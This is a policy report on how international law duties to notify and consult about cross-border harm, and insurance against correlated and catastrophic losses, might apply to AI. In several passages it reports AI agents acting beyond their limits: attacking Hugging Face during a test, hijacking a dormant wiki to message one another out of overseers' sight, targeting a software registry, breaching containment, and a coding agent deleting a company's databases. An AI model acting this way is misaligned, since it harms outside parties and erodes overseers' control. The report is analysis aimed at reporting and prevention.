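The rule comes from a dispute over a private smelter at Trail, British Columbia, just north of the American border. In the 1920s and 1930s, its sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged crops and timber in Washington State. Canada paid $350,000 for the early damage, and an arbitration tribunal awarded another $78,000 in 1938. In 1941 the tribunal ruled that no state may let anyone use its territory to injure another state with fumes, if the harm is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. It also set limits on how much sulphur the smelter could release in different weather.

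In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, turned this principle into 19 articles on prevention. They apply to lawful activities whose physical consequences could cause significant harm in another state, whether or not the two states share a border. In its commentary, the commission defines "significant" as more than detectable but not necessarily serious (International Law Commission, 2001). The articles cover a low chance of disaster as well as a high chance of lesser harm.

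The *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Centre for International Law, 2001) require anyone starting such an activity to get the government's permission, which must be based on a risk assessment. If the assessment finds a risk to another state, the government must send that state the findings and wait up to six months for a reply before deciding. The two states then look for a solution both can accept. If they fail, the first government may still allow the activity, but it must take the other state's interests into account.

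The Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities are not a treaty, though the UN General Assembly has taken note of them (Pemmaraju, 2023). The underlying duty is due diligence. A government must take care in proportion to the danger, but an accident does not by itself prove that it took too little.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, applied this duty in the Pulp Mills case of 2010. A 1975 treaty required Uruguay to inform a joint river commission before authorising two mills on the river it shares with Argentina, and Uruguay had not done so. The court found that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify, but it gave Argentina only a declaration of that breach. It also found that Argentina had not proved harmful pollution, and the one mill that was built kept running. The court added that general international law requires an environmental assessment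 when an industrial project may do significant harm across a border, and that due diligence includes supervising private operators.

These cases all involved neighbouring countries, but in July 2025 the same court advised that the duty also applies to greenhouse gases, which mix through the atmosphere and affect every country. A state can therefore owe a duty of care even when it cannot identify in advance who will be harmed.

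It is less clear how far the duty covers AI. A pathogen made with a model's help would certainly have physical consequences. A cyberattack that shut down hospital equipment probably would too, but one that only erased a company's records might not. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) avoids this problem by relying on human rights law, which requires states to protect people's lives. It argues that a state must address threats to life abroad that come from AI developed on its territory, and cites an opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights on environmental damage. The European Court of Human Rights has been more cautious. In 2024 it rejected a climate case that six young people in Portugal brought against 32 other countries, because those countries had no jurisdiction over the applicants.

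### How governments consult before a decision

Two European treaties set out procedures for meeting the general duty. The Espoo Convention of 1991 covers planned projects such as reactors, refineries and large dams. If a project is on the convention's list and is likely to cause significant harm in another country, the host government must notify that country as early as possible, and no later than it tells its own public.

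The other country then says whether it wants to take part. If it does, it receives the environmental assessment, and its residents may comment on the same terms as residents of the country planning the project. The two governments discuss alternatives, including dropping the project, and ways to reduce the harm. The country planning the project decides, but it must take due account of the comments and explain its reasons. A country that thinks it should have received a notice can ask for an expert inquiry.

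The Industrial Accidents Convention of 1992 followed a warehouse fire near Basel in 1986, which sent pesticides into the Rhine and killed fish far downstream. It applies to sites that hold more than a set quantity of a dangerous substance and where an accident could affect another country. Guidelines tell governments to look for sites within 15 kilometres of a border that could cause a fire, explosion or toxic cloud, and to consider separately those that could pollute shared rivers. The governments involved exchange information, make their emergency plans compatible and keep contact points for urgent warnings.

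A distance of 15 kilometres works for a toxic cloud, as a worst-case circle does, because the harm falls with distance from the source. For an AI model, every country with an internet connection might count as an affected state.

### Hinkley Point C

Governments can disagree about who is at risk even from a nuclear plant. In 2013, Britain gave planning consent for Hinkley Point C, a two-reactor plant on the Somerset coast, about 150 miles from Ireland. It did not notify other countries under the Espoo Convention because it had concluded that significant harm there was unlikely. An Taisce, an Irish heritage charity, challenged the decision in the English courts and lost in 2014.

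According to Energy Voice, the committee that oversees the Espoo Convention reported a "profound suspicion of non-compliance" because Britain had not notified countries that could be affected by an accident, however unlikely. The committee later found a breach and suggested that Britain consider refraining from further work at Hinkley Point (The Consultation Institute, *UN asks UK to suspend work on Hinkley Point*). But it needed the treaty's members to endorse its findings, and their June 2017 meeting ended without endorsing any decision (EUobserver, *Nuclear accountability curbed by EU politics and industry interests*, 2017).

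That same month, the committee for the Aarhus Convention, the treaty on public participation, adopted findings on complaints against Britain and Germany over the project, according to a reply in the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2017). The committee said authorities must consider how large a nuclear accident's effects would be, even if an accident is very unlikely. According to The Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention*, the British government still maintained that the plant would have no significant adverse effect on any other country's environment.

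In July 2017, four years after planning consent was granted, the UK government (2017) wrote to Germany, denying any breach and offering it a chance to comment on the current environmental information.

The two sides were using different tests. If each reactor has a one-in-10-million chance per year of an accident that seriously contaminates another country, the total chance for two reactors over 60 years is about one in 83,000. A government that asks whether harm is likely would not notify anyone, but one that applies the International Law Commission's definition would, because that definition includes a low probability of disaster.

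The disagreement has continued since the Hinkley case. In November 2025 the Espoo committee found that France had broken the convention when its regulator extended the life of the Tricastin-1 reactor without a cross-border assessment, according to Joint Project's *Lifetime extension of Tricastin-1 was found to be in non-compliance* (2025). The convention's members were due to consider the finding in December 2026.

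The likelihood test would be even harder to apply to AI, since nobody has decades of operating data to base an estimate on. A government that hosts a developer could decide a catastrophe is unlikely, and other countries could not easily show it was wrong. A duty to notify would be harder to evade if it depended on something testable, such as whether a model could carry out a particular kind of cyberattack.

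### Warning every country through a world body

Other treaties deal with emergencies whose victims a government cannot identify in advance. Five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If a release might cross a border and matter for radiation safety in another country, the country where the accident happened must immediately notify those that may be affected, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must also notify the IAEA, which passes the information to any member that asks. The notice covers the time, place and nature of the accident, and the country adds the likely cause, the weather and the expected path of the release as it learns them.

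The International Health Regulations, which took their present form in 2005, go further. A country reports to the World Health Organization (WHO), which informs the others. Some diseases, such as smallpox, always require a report. For other events, officials ask four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
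- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. The WHO may also act on information from other sources and ask the country to verify it. At the end of 2019, for example, the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan from a notice on a local website and from press reports. It asked China about the cases on 1 January and received a reply two days later.

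| | What triggers a warning | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espoo Convention | A listed project likely to cause significant harm abroad | Countries that may be affected | Before the decision |
| Industrial Accidents Convention | A hazardous site, or an accident there, that could affect another country | Countries that may be affected | During planning, and without delay after an accident |
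| Early Notification Convention | A nuclear accident that may cause a significant release across a border | Countries that may be affected and the IAEA | At once |
| International Health Regulations | A listed disease, or "yes" to two of four questions | The WHO, which informs other countries | Within 24 hours of the assessment |

Reporting a threat can harm the country that reports it. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, and within days many governments had banned travellers from southern Africa. A country that expects such bans has a reason to delay reporting until it is certain of the threat.

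### Who would warn whom about AI?

The system for reporting disease outbreaks looks like the best fit for an AI emergency. If a thief copied a frontier model, or a model escaped its developer's control, the home government could not know which countries to warn, but it could tell one world body, which could tell every country. The developer would know most about the event, so it would report to its own government first, but it should probably be able to contact the world body directly in case that government withheld the news.

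The four health questions would also need little rewriting to cover AI incidents. For example, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face during a test was unusual, and software that can reach one outside company over the internet can usually reach others abroad. Answering yes on these two points would be enough to require a report, even if the damage was small.

A government could base its warning on the notices used for nuclear accidents. It could state what happened and when, which AI model was involved, what systems the model could reach, whether copies remained outside the developer's control and what precautions to take. It would not need to describe how to repeat the attack. If the flaw is in one widely used program, the warning should go first to the company that maintains it, so that the company could prepare a repair before attackers learned of the flaw.

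Consultation before release is harder to apply to AI. The International Law Commission's six-month wait is longer than the five months between Anthropic's releases of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Consulting nearly 200 governments about each model would take much longer than consulting one neighbour about a reactor. Governments could instead agree in advance which test results are alarming enough to share, then share any that meet that standard.

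### International agreements and institutions for AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe may join, and the United States signed it that day. The treaty directs participating countries to exchange useful information about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that arise in research or in private companies. But it sets no deadline and does not list events that governments must report. Countries also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

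In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created an independent scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's job is to summarise research, and the dialogue lets governments and others discuss policy. Neither is tasked with receiving and verifying urgent reports, as the WHO is. The resolution also limits both to non-military uses of AI.

The EU and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. China was not a founding member. The institutes have staff who can test models, and they have run joint tests to compare their methods, so they are plausible contact points for warnings. However, membership does not oblige an institute to share an alarming result.

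Companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to tell one another about exploitable flaws, attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found few details about how they use the agreement. It may spread warnings faster than diplomats could, but governments are not parties to it.

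Compulsory incident reporting has developed mainly within national or regional law. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had required it for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own reporting laws.

### What developers report to the EU

The EU's system comes closest to a shared warning system. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). One report can therefore serve 27 countries. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may ease worries like those raised by South Africa's experience.

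OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, but its other incidents in 2026 showed gaps in the system. Its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for about two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September.

News reports conflict on whether OpenAI told the AI Office about the hijacked German wiki. In The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a Commission spokesperson confirms that a report arrived but will not say when OpenAI sent it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says that OpenAI did not report the incident.

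Euractiv also reports that, according to independent researchers, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. The Commission knew about the case but had received no formal report.

The deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice depend on the type of harm. As The Next Web points out, this leaves no obvious deadline for a model that misbehaves without causing damage. The wiki takeover, which caused no measurable harm, is one such case. A nuclear regulator would want to know about a near miss because the next incident might cause harm. The four health questions would handle a case like the wiki takeover better, since an event can be unusual and likely to spread before it hurts anyone.

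Article 55 also leaves a gap for models that a company has not released, because it applies once a model is on the market. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was internal. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the attack was reportable anyway but that future incidents may not be. The Industrial Accidents Convention has no such gap, because it applies to a dangerous site whether or not the operator has sold anything.

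### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 1 August 2026 (ARY News, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026). On 2 August it gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It first used that power later that month, when it demanded information from leading developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

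*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises press reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the testing incidents, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. An expert panel helped write the questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* explains that the companies had to describe every case in which a model breached containment, say whether the EU was affected and list the changes they had made since.

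The European Commission recruited some of the panel's 60 members from outside the EU, including from the United States, China and Britain. Members serve in a personal capacity and sign a declaration of confidentiality, so they do not pass information to their own governments.

By early December the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people Bloomberg interviewed, who said the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts research. The Commission could argue that they failed to assess the risks of their internal work properly, but some lawyers doubt that the act covers tests at all.

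These questions came months after the incidents, too late to help a European company defend itself. They resemble an accident investigation more than an early warning. They also went directly to the companies, so they did not depend on the American government notifying Europe.

### Secrecy, attribution and private developers

International rules on warning and consulting other countries already allow governments to keep some secrets. The International Law Commission's articles let a state withhold information that is vital to its security or that would reveal industrial secrets, as long as it shares what it can in good faith. The nuclear convention lets each government decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. A treaty on AI would probably need similar exceptions, but these could make it much less useful. The American tests of models' cyber abilities are classified, and if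 the United States shared a result that would help other countries protect themselves, rivals would also learn what it can do.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) treats rivalry between countries as a central obstacle to lasting international arrangements for AI harm. Yet the Soviet Union joined the nuclear convention during the Cold War. Late notification had just damaged its government's reputation, and warning other countries of approaching radiation revealed few military secrets. AI warnings might be acceptable for the same reason if they covered only the danger and the precautions.

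A duty to warn before harm occurs is easier to apply than a duty to pay afterward, because a warning doesn't require deciding which state is responsible. In the Trail case, scientists could trace the fumes to one smelter. But if a criminal in one country runs a stolen American model on servers in another and attacks a third, it is unclear which state should have prevented the harm. The developer can report the loss of the model without settling that question, although a duty to warn works only if the developer notices the problem or someone else can report it.

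Private ownership of AI developers need not exempt a state from these duties. Private companies owned the smelter at Trail and the mill in Uruguay, and in both cases the state still had the duty of care. But a government can share only what it knows, so it needs a law that requires developers to report to it. California's SB 53 requires such reports but sets up no channel for sharing them with other countries.

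The EU can question American developers because they want to sell to its 450 million residents. A small country has much less leverage, and a company might leave its market to avoid a fine. It would depend on someone else to pass on a warning, but Article 55 does not require the AI Office to alert governments outside the EU.

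## When a loss can be insured

The owners of reactors and oil tankers must usually carry insurance or similar cover so that they can compensate accident victims. Insurers can offer this cover because they can estimate how often accidents happen and because an accident at one site rarely causes another elsewhere. Some AI losses lack at least one of these features.

### How pooling works

Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year, and one firm's loss makes no other firm's loss more likely. The average loss is $10,000 per firm, but any one firm loses either nothing or $1 million, which could ruin it. An insurer that covers them all can expect about 100 claims a year, totalling about $100 million. In about 95 per cent of years it will receive between 80 and 120 claims.

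Each firm can therefore exchange a small chance of ruin for a predictable premium of somewhat more than $10,000. The extra covers the insurer's running costs and the capital it keeps for bad years.

As an insurer pools a larger number of similar, independent risks, its average loss per policy varies less. This follows from the law of large numbers, which *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) describes as a central idea of insurance economics.

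An insurer with too much of one risk can buy cover from a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. The economists Cutler and Zeckhauser explain that reinsurance moves concentrated risks, and risks that are large for a whole society, to those best able to bear them. A reinsurer can combine the risks of Florida hurricanes and Japanese earthquakes because neither causes the other. It would gain much less by combining policies from two countries whose companies all use the same AI model.

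### The conditions of insurability

In 1982 Baruch Berliner published a list of criteria for telling insurable risks from uninsurable ones. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses the list to six conditions. It applies them to hallucination, in which an AI system makes a false statement, and to the failure of a foundation model, a general model that many companies build products on.

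| Condition | Hallucination | Failure of a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Met | Met |
| The insurer can estimate their likelihood and cost | Met | Partly met |
| Losses are independent of one another | Met | Not met |
| The largest possible loss has a limit | Met | Not met |
| Buyer and insurer can agree on a premium | Met | Not met |
| The buyer does not cause the loss on purpose or become careless once insured | Met | Met |

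The last condition includes moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Leung and colleagues see little moral hazard in the second case because a company that buys a model can't do much to make it fail.

Hallucinations are independent of one another only as long as no change to the underlying model affects all its users. If an update makes a popular model invent court cases more often, many law firms may face claims in the same month.

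The risk may be easier to estimate than the lack of past accidents suggests. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a 1981 study of the premiums that American insurers charged for nuclear reactors. The premiums implied one serious accident in about 400 years of reactor operation, while a government-commissioned study had estimated one in 20,000 years. A later review of accident records found the insurers' figure more accurate. Premiums also include a margin for uncertainty, so the insurers may have expected accidents less often than that, but they still set a sensible price with very little data.

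AI risk is harder to price because it changes so quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so last year's claims may be a poor guide to next year's.

### How correlation weakens a pool

Insurers call losses correlated when they strike many customers together because of a shared cause. Suppose each policy's loss has variance σ², a measure of how widely it spreads around its average, and any two policies have correlation ρ. The variance of total losses for n policies is then:

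nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The formula adds the variances of the n policies and a term of ρσ² for each ordered pair of different policies. With 10,000 policies there are nearly 100 million of these terms, so even a weak correlation between losses matters.

The standard deviation, σ, is the square root of the total variance. It shows roughly how far a typical year's losses are from the average. In the example of 10,000 firms, σ is about $99,500.

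| How the firms' losses are linked | Correlation (ρ) | Expected total loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | $100 million | About $10 million |
| Weakly linked | 0.01 | $100 million | About $100 million |
| One shared failure hits every firm | 1 | $100 million | About $1 billion |

Even a correlation of 0.01 can make the insurer's payouts vary widely from year to year. A correlation of about that size would arise if, in half of all years, no firm could suffer a loss and, in the other half, every firm had a 2 per cent chance of one. The insurer would then pay nothing in some years and about $200 million in others.

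Selling more policies wouldn't help much. At a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation with a million firms would still be about as large as the expected loss, just as it is with 10,000. If the million firms' losses were independent, it would be only 1 per cent of the expected loss.

The standard deviation can also understate how bad the worst year could be. If the firms' losses were independent except for a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a failure that hit them all, the correlation would again be about 0.01 and the standard deviation would still be about $100 million, but the insurer could one day owe $10 billion. Trout and colleagues warn that when one event can cost far more than all the others, each new policy may increase the possible catastrophic loss faster than it adds premiums to cover it.

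This makes cover for correlated losses expensive even when the average loss is small. The insurer would need about $10 billion to pay every claim after a shared failure. If investors wanted an extra 5 per cent a year for putting that money at risk, the capital would cost about $500 million a year, or $50,000 per firm, on top of the $10,000 expected loss. If losses were independent, $30 million of capital would be enough for almost any year, and the same return would cost $150 per firm.

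### Why AI losses may be correlated

Many companies depend on the same few AI models, and Trout and colleagues describe other ways AI losses could happen at the same time. Three cloud companies supply about 60 per cent of the computing, storage and networking that AI agents use, so an outage at one could stop many agents. A single trick might get past the safeguards of many models. Agents could also trigger one another, as trading programs have in sudden market crashes.

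Legal changes, like technical failures, can cause widespread losses. A court ruling could make thousands of companies liable for something their AI systems had been doing all along. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring parts of American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

Insurers cover hurricanes, which also produce many claims at once. But Leung and colleagues point out that a storm comes from outside the insured businesses and that scientists can measure its strength. There is no comparable measure of strength for a faulty model update, which makes it harder to write a reinsurance contract that pays out when one happens.

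Some features of the AI market reduce the correlation. Developers sell several models that fail in different ways, most companies that build AI products keep a backup from another provider, and providers can often fix a shared flaw quickly. The correlation may therefore be low, but the insurer in the example would need to know whether it was zero or 0.01. AI insurers have not published enough claims data to determine this. For now they mostly protect themselves with low limits and exclusions.

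### When a company cannot pay for the harm it causes

Liability is supposed to make companies careful by making them pay for the harm they do. It works less well on a company that is judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the damages a court might order. The economist Steven Shavell explained that such a company will disregard any liability beyond its assets.

Suppose a developer could spend $300 million a year on a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss by one percentage point. The precaution would save society an expected $1 billion a year, so it is well worth buying. But if the developer has only $20 billion to lose, the precaution saves it an expected $200 million a year. A developer that considered only its own money would not buy the precaution unless it had about $30 billion at stake.

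Trout describes an effect that works the other way. A company that goes bankrupt loses whatever it saved by neglecting safety, so precautions cost it slightly less than they seem to. The effect is small for rare disasters. If the developer still had a 1 per cent chance of bankruptcy after taking the precaution, it would be worth only $3 million. Trout also reports strong evidence from environmental law that companies take less care when they can escape liability through bankruptcy.

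A company can be judgment-proof even when the harm it causes is not catastrophic. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies Shavell's argument to AI legal advice, which often comes from young companies with little money. If such a service gave many clients the wrong filing deadline, the clients' losses could easily exceed the company's assets.

Insurance could pay these victims, and premiums would make the company pay some of the expected cost in advance. But a judgment-proof company has little reason to insure against damages it would never have to pay, so the law may have to require insurance.

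### How much private insurers could cover

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company and was also lead author on the 2026 report on insuring AI agents, estimates that one company could buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover. The largest property and liability policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, appear to be in the low billions of dollars, and some companies combine several. American property and liability insurers had a total surplus of about $1.1 trillion, but that money has to support all their other policies too.

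He thinks Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay $20 billion themselves, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in mid-2025. Many smaller AI developers probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge, because they were losing money but might have been able to raise more, unless the disaster frightened investors away. Both companies' finances have changed considerably since then.

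Trout previously argued that judgment-proofness was the main reason AI developers might take too little care. He now thinks other pressures, such as the race for market share, matter at least as much. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

That argument is reasonable for a $20 billion loss, but not for the worst harms. Trout and colleagues estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States roughly $20 trillion in 2026 dollars. A developer with $400 billion in assets that caused a similar pandemic could pay only 2 per cent of that, and another $20 billion of insurance would raise the share to just 2.1 per cent. Even the richest developers are therefore judgment-proof against a loss of this size.

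Trout and colleagues set a limit for a whole event instead of for one company. They expect private insurers to offer some cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than about $50 billion and almost none above that. Elsewhere in their report they say private capacity runs out beyond the low tens of billions, so the $50 billion figure is a rough guide. Private insurers paid more than $40 billion after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, but they had long experience of hurricanes and had spread the risk among reinsurers around the world.

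### What "uninsurable" can mean

People may call a loss uninsurable because insurers have not worked out a price, because the price is too high, because private insurers lack the money, or because no insurance could ever cover it. Better information can solve the first problem but not the last.

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers in the United States usually covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. World Insurance Report's *The limits of insurability* describes how the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, then urged insurers to consider the largest possible loss as well as the largest probable one.

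After the September 11 attacks, terrorism cover quickly became expensive or unavailable. Chicago's O'Hare airport had paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of cover, but now paid $6.9 million for $150 million, about 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Many insurers excluded terrorism altogether. Some airlines and builders could no longer meet their lenders' insurance requirements, so aircraft stayed on the ground and construction stopped until governments stepped in.

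The attacks changed insurers' beliefs about terrorism much faster than they could have changed the danger itself. The Society of Actuaries' *What is (re)Insurable?* calls the boundary between offering and refusing cover fragile, because it depends on market conditions and uncertainty as well as on the risk. Leung and colleagues similarly treat an exclusion as an insurer's choice, not as proof that nobody could cover the loss. An insurer may exclude AI from a policy because it doesn't know what to charge.

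The cyber insurance market has grown even though cyber risk meets Berliner's conditions poorly. In 2015 Biener and colleagues concluded from 994 cyber losses and earlier research that linked losses, scarce data and insurers' limited knowledge of their customers were holding the market back. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers' claims that year came to only 32.4 per cent of premiums, according to Trout. Premiums rose sharply after claims surged in 2020 and 2021, then fell back. But insurers have stayed profitable partly by excluding or limiting cover for the most catastrophic cyber losses, so their record does not show that they could pay for such a loss.

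Life insurers had included pandemics in their models and coped fairly well with Covid-19. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not expected long lockdowns, and some learned in court that their policies did not exclude pandemics as they had thought. These insurers could price the risk more carefully next time, but they could not cover all of it. The $20 trillion American loss was about 18 times the surplus of the country's property and liability insurers, and only governments could provide most of the money for a loss of that size.

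No insurer or government could cover human extinction, since nobody would be left to pay or receive a claim. Trout argues that insurance might still reduce the danger indirectly. If smaller AI disasters share some causes with extinction, insurers that made those disasters less likely could make extinction less likely too. This approach would not help if no smaller accidents gave warning of the danger.

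## How much AI harm is local and insurable

Most recorded AI harms are local, unlike a pandemic. They include a wrong answer about an airfare, a faked video call and a false accusation, each with a victim and a cost that a court could identify. If most AI harm is like this, ordinary liability law and insurance could deal with much of it, and AI would be more like a chemical plant than its worst cases suggest. But a few enormous losses can outweigh thousands of small ones, so even if most incidents are local and insurable, most of the money lost may not be.

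### What the incident databases contain

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three public databases and found 9,001 AI incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. About two-thirds came from a monitor that groups news reports about AI and is run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. A language model sorted the incidents by type of harm, and its labels closely matched a human's on a sample of 100.

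The most detailed breakdown covers 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In 796 of them (42 per cent), an AI system made an error, broke down or came under attack. About 200 involved discrimination or toxic content that affected groups of people or society. Only 169 (9 per cent) involved what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, such as disinformation, damage to the supply of news, and concentration of power.

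These databases depend on press coverage, so they over-represent incidents at large, English-speaking companies. Five companies account for 76 per cent of the 1,901 incidents. OpenAI is not among the five because it was privately owned, although only Alphabet is linked to more incidents. The databases count a misleading picture in a search result and a fatal car crash as one incident each, and the researchers had no data on costs.

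A database also cannot include catastrophes that have not happened, so the record would probably look much the same whether the yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic was one in 100 or one in a million.

### What recorded harms have cost

Court cases and police reports provide some of the missing figures. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* describes the airline, defamation and video-call cases below. The other two come from court records.

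| Kind of harm | What happened | Who suffered the loss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty advice | Air Canada's chatbot promised a discount that did not exist | One passenger | C$812, including interest and fees |
| Defamation | Google's AI summary wrongly named Wolf River Electric as a defendant in a lawsuit | One company | At least $110 million, according to the company's claim |
| Fraud | Criminals used deepfakes of colleagues on a video call to deceive an employee of Arup, an engineering firm | One company | About $25 million |
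| Wrongful death | A Tesla using driver assistance hit two people in Florida and killed one | Two people and their families | $243 million, in a 2025 jury verdict that Tesla contested |
| Copyright | Anthropic downloaded pirated books | Authors and publishers of about 500,000 books | $1.5 billion settlement |

The largest figure is more than two million times the smallest, but all five cases had identifiable victims. The copyright settlement came to about $3,000 a book, an ordinary sum for a legal claim. The total was high because one company had copied so many books.

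Cyber intrusions are harder to place in a table like this. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the main victim was one company. But the NotPetya attack, which did not use AI and caused $10 billion in damage, also began with one company's software. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses losses from related fields to estimate how expensive mistakes by AI agents could become. The losses range from small customer disputes to software outages costing hundreds of millions of dollars and a billion-dollar disruption of payment systems.

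Court records have their own biases. A victim has to know that AI was involved, find a lawyer and have enough at stake to sue. A company may claim far more than it receives, and the terms of some settlements are secret. In January 2026, for example, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle suits over the deaths and self-harm of teenagers without publishing the terms. Some victims also lose, as a radio host did when he sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had invented an accusation that he embezzled money. A Georgia judge ruled against him in 2025, partly because the only person who read the accusation had not believed it.

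Police figures are incomplete for similar reasons. The FBI recorded $893 million in American fraud losses involving AI last year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* That figure leaves out losses to victims who never reported the fraud or never realised that a voice was fake.

### Harms that nobody can claim for

Liability insurance pays only if someone has a legal claim against the policyholder, so it does not cover some AI harms that are much smaller than a pandemic.

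Allmendinger and colleagues compared each of the 1,901 incidents with the risks the company had described to investors. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk, before the incident or soon afterwards, for 67 per cent of system failures but only 2 per cent of social system harms. In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search results cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent, a type of risk Google had not disclosed.

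The researchers think companies leave out social harms because these rarely cost them anything. If disinformation makes a whole population slightly worse informed, no single person has suffered enough to sue. The data cannot rule out another explanation, that companies expect a cost but fail to disclose it. But if the researchers are right, better pricing by insurers would not help, because a company has no reason to insure against a claim that nobody can bring.

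Fraud is different because victims can often insure their own money against it, even if the company whose AI the criminal used owes nothing. A broker told Leader's Edge (2025) that many cyber insurers were adding wording to confirm that they cover payment frauds like the deepfake fraud at Arup.

### Silent cover and the Verisk exclusions

Many business insurance policies were written before generative AI became common and neither mention nor exclude it, so insurers may have to pay for losses it causes. They call this silent cover.

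Whether an insurance policy pays can depend on how a court describes the event. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the databases and backups of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds. The agent was using an access token that gave it too many permissions, so nobody had broken in. If PocketOS had a policy that covered only unauthorised access, the insurer could argue that it owed nothing.

Insurers may also be carrying more of this risk than they realise. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

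An insurer can end silent cover by adding an exclusion, which is wording that removes a kind of loss from the policy. Verisk, a company that writes standard forms for American insurers, made three exclusions for generative AI available from January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, lists what each one removes:

| Form | Part of the policy | Losses removed if they arise from generative AI |
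|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

If a restaurant's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a dish contains no nuts and the customer has an allergic reaction, an insurer using CG 40 47 would not pay for the injury. An insurer using CG 40 48 might still pay for it, but would not pay if the same chatbot falsely accused a rival restaurant of poisoning people, because "personal and advertising injury" includes defamation.

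Regulators have mostly accepted such exclusions. By April 2026, state commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI losses, according to a report by the technology news site The Information, cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. CSIS also says that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions during the year.

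Approval only permits an insurer to use an exclusion, so these figures do not show how many businesses have lost cover. In July, Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, told Jergler that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. A lawyer quoted in the same article expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would hold back, because a policy that excludes AI is less attractive to a business that uses it everywhere.

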